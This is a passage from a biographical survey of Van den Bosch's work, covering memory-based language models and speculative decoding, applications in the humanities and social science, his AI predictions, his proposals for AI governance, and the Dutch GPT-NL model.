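Because TRIBL2 keeps its training examples, it can also reproduce its training text. The team tested this on a sample of about 487,000 tokens from that text. With only the sample in memory, the program reproduced 96.3% of the tokens. With 100 million tokens in memory, the figure fell to 82.5%, because a given sequence of four tokens more often had several continuations, and the program chose the most common one.

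These figures are for single tokens. At 82.5%, the program would get ten in a row right about 15% of the time if errors were spread at random. But errors occur where a sequence is common and has many continuations, so the program probably reproduces unusual passages, such as names, addresses and telephone numbers, better than average. It may need only one occurrence in the training text to do this, whereas neural models mostly reproduce text that occurs frequently in their training data.

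Van den Bosch and his co-authors count "intentional memorization" among Olifant's strengths. It is a copyright and privacy liability when the training text comes from the open web, as EduFineWeb does, because the developer could hardly deny that the model contains that text. Reproducing public documents such as legislation word for word is harmless and often useful.

The same property could help authors and people whose data are in the model. The team suggest labelling each stored example, so that a user could trace a prediction to a particular document and a developer could find and delete everything from one source. *Position Paper*, by Zanzotto, Ruzzetti and colleagues, likewise proposes a language model that stores text explicitly, partly to allow texts to be removed on request. Olifant does not yet have the labels, so a user can see which stored sequences led to an answer but not who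 wrote them. Adding the labels would increase its already heavy use of memory.

### Helping a larger model

In the 2026 paper, Van den Bosch uses Olifant for speculative decoding, which suits it better than writing text by itself. In this method, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and a large model checks them all at once, accepting the draft up to the first token that it would not have chosen itself. Olifant's mistakes therefore waste time but do not lower the quality of the text. The large model accepts or rejects suggestions, as a person did in Van den Bosch's earlier programs.

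Van den Bosch used IGTree to write the drafts and Mistral-7B, a neural model from 2023, to check them, all on a single Apple desktop computer. He trained separate Olifant models on general, medical and legal text. The best result was on European Union legislation, where drafts of eight tokens made generation 2.43 times as fast and cut energy use per token by a factor of 2.51.

In that test, Mistral recalculated the whole preceding text at every step. Most systems avoid this by keeping intermediate results in a cache. On legal text, a cache alone made Mistral about seven times as fast. Adding Olifant, with drafts of three tokens, made it another 1.25 times as fast and reduced energy use from 102 to 93 joules per 100 tokens. Van den Bosch also describes this as 14 times less energy than without a cache or drafts, but the cache alone reduces energy use by a factor of about 13. On general and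 medical text, Olifant increased speed by at most 9% and saved no energy. Using TinyLlama as the drafting model reduced the speed by more than half.

Legal text suits the method because lawmakers reuse many phrases. Nearly three quarters of the distinct four-token sequences in a typical legal text also appeared in other legal texts in the test, compared with 15% for medical text and 27% for general text. Although the legal model was the smallest of the four in the study, with 94 million training tokens, it did far better on legislation than a general model with over a billion. The test documents came from the same collection as the training documents, so it is uncertain how well the model would do on legal text from elsewhere.

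In *SSSD*, Marzollo, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) describe another way of drafting that takes little computation. They report that it makes generation up to 2.9 times as fast without any training, and that it copes well with changes of language and subject. The two sets of results come from different experiments, so they do not show which method is faster. Van den Bosch leaves for later work a direct comparison with rival methods that look up stored text. He is also experimenting with a version of Olifant that keeps track of the text in progress, which would bring back the recency effect he studied in 2011.

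## Research on language and culture, and public views on AI

Van den Bosch has also applied his methods to questions from biologists, historians, folklorists and dialect researchers. He described several of these projects in *Taal in uitvoering* (roughly, "Language at work"), his inaugural address in Nijmegen in November 2012. For every field, his advice was to take the texts as they are, collect many examples with known answers, and let the program determine which words matter.

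Biologists who study disappearing species need the locations recorded in old field notes. A note from a 1968 expedition to Suriname, in the logbooks of the Naturalis museum in Leiden, describes a frog under a piece of rotten wood at the foot of the Brownsberg. In 2009 Van den Bosch and colleagues trained a program to pick out such details. It relied only on clues such as the words for "under", "shrub" and "forest", without using grammar, and he judged its error rate quite reasonable.

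In 2010, Van den Bosch and two colleagues built a program to help historians of the labour movement find newspaper reports of threatened strikes. It learned to recognise these reports by words such as *rijksbemiddelaar* (state mediator) and "threatening", especially in combination. He compared it to a spam filter in reverse, and hoped that such filters would let historians do large-scale studies of events that in the end did not happen.

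Stories are harder to match, because two people may describe the same event without sharing a single sentence. Van den Bosch worked with folktale researchers at the Meertens Institute, years before he became its director, on recognising a recurring motif, such as a devilish dog that carries someone off to hell, however the storyteller words it. Matching eyewitness accounts was still an open problem in 2012. His example was a diary from Nijmegen in September 1944, which mentions a Dutchman lying dead beside a small American tank. The man may have been the resistance fighter Jan van Hoof, who died while guiding two British soldiers in an armoured vehicle.

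### Word order in Dutch dialects

*A quantitative-theoretical analysis of syntactic microvariation* (2019), by Jeroen van Craenenbroeck, Marjo van Koppen and Van den Bosch, examines how much of the variation in verb order between Dutch dialects comes from their grammar. In a Dutch subordinate clause, the verbs come at the end, and their order can vary. "That he has read the book" can end in *heeft gelezen* ("has read") or *gelezen heeft* ("read has"). Three verbs have six possible orders, and dialects differ in which ones they allow.

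Their data came from the Syntactic Atlas of the Dutch Dialects, for which fieldworkers had questioned speakers in 267 places. The three linguists used correspondence analysis, a statistical technique that placed two word orders close together if they tended to occur in the same dialects. They then looked for properties from existing theories of verb clusters that matched the main patterns. They concluded that three grammatical settings, which vary by dialect, together account for a large part of the variation, and that the rest has causes outside the grammar.

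Here the computer helped to choose between linguistic theories, whereas in the field notes it had replaced theory. The statistics show which orders occur together but not why, so the explanation depends on the properties the linguists thought to test.

### Vaccination on Twitter

*Monitoring stance towards vaccination in twitter messages* (2020), by Florian Kunneman, Van den Bosch and others, dealt with a problem for health authorities, who want to notice early when people turn against vaccination. The usual tool was sentiment analysis, which measures whether a message has a positive or negative tone. But tone is a poor guide to opinion, because a supporter of vaccination can write angrily about people who refuse it.

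The researchers labelled Dutch tweets containing vaccination-related words by the writer's stance, then trained several kinds of classifier on different amounts of data, with stricter or looser labelling. The best was a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between classes instead of comparing each case with stored examples. For tweets against vaccination, it had an F1 score of 0.36, compared with 0.25 for sentiment analysis. The F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, combines the share of flagged tweets that are really against vaccination with the share of all tweets against vaccination that the classifier finds.

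Kunneman and his co-authors could adjust the program to find 60% of the negative tweets without many more false alarms. They concluded that it could reduce how much a human reviewer had to read but could not do the job alone.

### Reading and eye movements

With Jinbiao Yang and the psycholinguist Stefan Frank, Van den Bosch studied the units in which people read. They used programs to divide English and Dutch text into recurring chunks, some shorter than a word and some longer, for *Unsupervised Text Segmentation Predicts Eye Fixations During Reading* (2022). These chunks were better than words at predicting where readers' eyes came to rest.

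The result fits the idea in his Nijmegen address that people may store frequent phrases whole. One of his examples was *een eigen huis* ("a house of one's own"), which implies that the owner bought the house, although neither "own" nor "house" implies that by itself. But the evidence is indirect, because a chunk can predict eye movements well without being a unit in the reader's memory.

### Cultural AI

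In his profile on Zotero, a website for sharing references, Van den Bosch lists "computational humanities, and its reverse, cultural AI" among his interests. Computational humanities uses computers to study culture, while cultural AI uses knowledge of culture to help computer programs account for the cultural and historical bias in their material.

Old newspapers contain names for groups of people that were ordinary at the time but are now insulting. A search tool that removes these words falsifies the source, but repeating them without comment may pass on the prejudice. A list of forbidden words is not enough, because many such words are harmless in other contexts. In *Contextual Profiling of Charged Terms in Historical Newspapers* (2023), Ryan Brate, Marieke van Erp and Van den Bosch therefore studied the text surrounding these words.

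In a later paper on prejudice against poor people, he and his co-authors use causal models to test whether references to poverty make comments about Black people more likely to raise stigmatising topics. He had presented the wider subject at a Greek AI conference in September 2022, in a talk that the computer-science bibliography dblp lists as "Words matter: Case studies in Cultural AI".

### Translation without linguistic knowledge

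His public predictions about AI go back at least to an interview from about 2008, *Geld verdienen* ("Making money"). He expected machine translation to earn a five or a six out of ten within a few years, roughly the pass mark in Dutch schools. He thought human translators would still have to check the text but would have much less routine work to do. He was confident because of a new technique that Google had just begun to use for Dutch and that he was testing himself.

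By the time of the Nijmegen address, Google Translate handled more than sixty languages, and he pointed out that it did so without any linguistic knowledge. The program searched a huge store of translated text for similar sentences and built its translation from their translations. It worked better with phrases than with single words. The Dutch word *beroep*, for example, can mean "profession", but *beroep op* usually corresponds to "appeal to" or "call on". A system trained on the proceedings of the European Parliament had stored the whole phrase, so it could avoid translating *beroep* as "profession" there.

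Van den Bosch thought linguists could learn from the phrases that a translation program needs to store whole. Linguists have long disputed how far the meaning of a phrase is the sum of the meanings of its words, and the stored phrases are often those whose meaning is not that sum. Engineers who only wanted good translations had therefore accidentally produced one answer to the question. He called his research programme "implicit linguistics" and traced it to his doctoral work, in which programs pronounced new words better when he gave them less theory. He made an exception for tasks such as parsing, where the required answer is itself a grammatical analysis.

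Today's language models translate fluently although nobody gives them rules of grammar, which bears out his main point. He also expected that no single system would solve everything and that each new question would need its own program. That no longer holds, but he had called separate programs a good alternative only as long as nobody could fit enough knowledge of the world into one large model. After three years of generative AI, the science journalist Bennie Mols wrote that large language models had become general-purpose systems and had gained general abilities just from predicting words. One such model can now do most of the tasks in the address. Small specialised programs still cost less, as does Olifant.

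### The 2021 interview

In October 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, Van den Bosch told *IP*, a Dutch magazine for information professionals, that interest in AI comes in waves (van den Dool, 2021, *Van forensisch onderzoek tot taalmachinetrends*). Neural networks had attracted attention in the 1960s and again in the 1990s, and a third wave was under way. He said that research progresses more steadily, and that what outsiders take for a breakthrough is often an old technique in a new form, or one trained on far more data. ChatGPT largely fits this description, since it came from a long line of language models. But public interest has grown a great deal since the interview, and the third wave has not yet receded.

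He expected translation programs to keep improving as they received more text, but only up to a point, because they had trouble understanding the world behind the language, including each culture's rules and preferences. He added that programs already achieved a lot by searching the whole internet for the best match, and that progress could be faster than expected if better learning methods needed less data.

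Five years later the evidence is mixed. Van der Meulen (2026) writes in *Dutch Needs Its Own AI Models* that ChatGPT and similar systems are highly proficient in Dutch but struggle with Dutch and Flemish culture, so culture is still a weak point, as Van den Bosch had said. Van der Meulen attributes this to the training text, most of which is in other languages, mainly English. Developers could reduce that problem with more Dutch and Flemish material, so this weakness does not show that learning from text has reached a limit.

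Van den Bosch's main concern in the interview was "garbage in, garbage out". A language model bases its answers on all the texts in its training data, and some of them may be racist or hateful. He therefore considered recognising sarcasm, emotions and toxic language an important next step. Developers have since tuned their chatbots towards non-discrimination, Zajko (2025) writes, and the chatbots typically affirm that all people are equal when users ask about marginalised groups. This tuning changes the answers but does not remove hateful text from the original training data.

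He also thought that more regulation might be necessary, because many people who use AI systems are unable to question them critically. He said AI weapons were "a very bad idea" and gave the example of an armed drone that searches for its target using a photograph. He thought such weapons were already technically possible and that justified ethical concern was holding people back. The European Union has since adopted its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 but does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

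### Three conditions for governing AI

After the release of ChatGPT, Van den Bosch wrote about regulation in more detail with two Utrecht colleagues, Fabian Ferrari and José van Dijck. In autumn 2023 they published a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on foundation models, the large general models on which companies build chatbots and other products. Scientists cannot properly test or replicate results from a model if its owner keeps the training data and procedures secret. The three therefore wanted such models to be open, so that outsiders could inspect and replicate them in detail, and public, so that everyone could use them like a utility, according to *Foundation models and the privatization of public knowledge* (2023), a summary by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society.

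A longer article, *Observe, inspect, modify*, followed online in November 2023 and in print in May 2025. In it, Ferrari, Van Dijck and Van den Bosch set three conditions for effective oversight: industrial observability, public inspectability and technical modifiability. Ferrari explains these conditions further in *The Governance of Generative AI* (2025), a book chapter that draws on the joint work.

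Observability requires regulators and researchers to follow the whole system: the chips and data centres, the model that runs on them, and the applications that people see. They have to keep doing so because developers constantly change their models. Politicians and the public pay most attention to the applications, which makes this harder. If two authorities disagree about what a generative AI system is, they will also have difficulty supervising it together.

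Inspectability requires developers to give outsiders access to the model's parts. The three authors distinguished five kinds of information, and Ferrari also specifies who could change each kind.

| Part of the model | What an inspector would examine | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| General training data | Text, images or video | Developers, before training |
| Data for fine-tuning (extra training for a particular use) | Dialogues and labelled text | Companies that adapt the model |
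| Design of the neural network | Configuration file | Developers, and users if they can retrain the model |
| Trained model | File with the model's parameters | Developers, or users who train their own model |
| Programs for training and producing output | Computer code | Developers, or users who train their own model |

Companies have little reason to provide all this, since secrecy protects them from competitors. The documentation they do publish is often too thin to be useful. Openness can also conflict with safety. Ferrari mentions Alpaca, an open model that Stanford University took offline over safety concerns, and notes that a closed model with good safeguards may be the better option. He therefore favours degrees of access over a choice between fully open and fully closed.

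Modifiability means that regulators can have a model changed to protect public values, for example by making the developer remove personal data or reduce bias. The main practical difficulty is timing, because once training is over, changing the training data has no effect unless the developer retrains the model, which is expensive. Ferrari sees no point in editing the parameters by hand, but fine-tuning changes them too, so a finished model is easier to adjust than his table suggests. Removing the influence of one document from a neural network is much harder, a problem that the proposed source labels would solve for Olifant. The power to order changes also carries a political risk. Ferrari gives the example of China, where the rules on labelling AI-generated content also serve censorship.

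Ferrari completed his chapter in December 2023, when the AI Act had not been finalised, and criticised the draft's lack of detail about what regulators could inspect. The final law goes further. Makers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, and tell the maker to restrict or withdraw it. Independent researchers and the public gain much less than the Commission.

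Other scholars see the companies' power as a deeper problem. In the same book as Ferrari, Lisanne Hummel argues that the Act concentrates on how people use AI in high-risk sectors and neglects large technology companies' control over its development. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* proposes three different conditions: the public must be able to organise, power must be divided, and people must have access to independent information. It does not discuss the Utrecht article, but it covers something that article's three conditions leave out, the ability of people outside the company to put pressure on a regulator. Without that pressure, a regulator could have every file in the table and still not act.

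Van den Bosch has said little in public about catastrophic risk from AI, or about alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The joint article's abstract urges readers to see AI systems as "negotiable objects" and not as "mysterious forces that pose existential risks for humanity". This is advice on how to think about regulation, not an estimate of the danger. Ferrari goes further in a chapter written without Van den Bosch, where he dismisses human extinction as a speculative basis for oversight. Van den Bosch's own work from 2026 is about Olifant and the energy use of language models.

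### GPT-NL

In 2024 Van den Bosch discussed the Dutch language model GPT-NL in an interview with SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research. The Centre for Digital Humanities gives the interview's title as "AI lets scientists work magic with language". SURF is developing GPT-NL with two other non-profit organisations, the research organisation TNO and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. When the project began in November 2023, the three presented it as a step towards digital sovereignty and towards AI that people can check, according to TNO's *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model* (2023).

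The developers are training the model from scratch on lawfully obtained data instead of adapting an American one. They later added material from Dutch news media. Selmar Smit, one of the project's founders, told IO+ that this was "the biggest milestone so far". Existing models now write Dutch well, so TNO's description of their Dutch as little more than translated English data seems too harsh. The complaint about their knowledge of Dutch culture has more support.

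The government provided 13.5 million euros for GPT‑NL, while the largest technology companies invest billions, and Computer Weekly doubted early on whether it would be enough. The developers did produce a model. In February 2026, CIO Platform announced it in *Dutch GPT‑NL is ready for use* (2026) as an alternative for universities, researchers and public authorities, and in March the jury of the Dutch AI Award praised it.

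In September, van der Meulen reported that only a few selected users were testing GPT-NL, so "ready for use" was somewhat optimistic. Public money paid for the model, but it is not yet public in the sense that Van den Bosch and his colleagues meant in 2023, because most people cannot use it. TNO is aiming it at professional users, so wider access may depend on what the developers decide after the tests.
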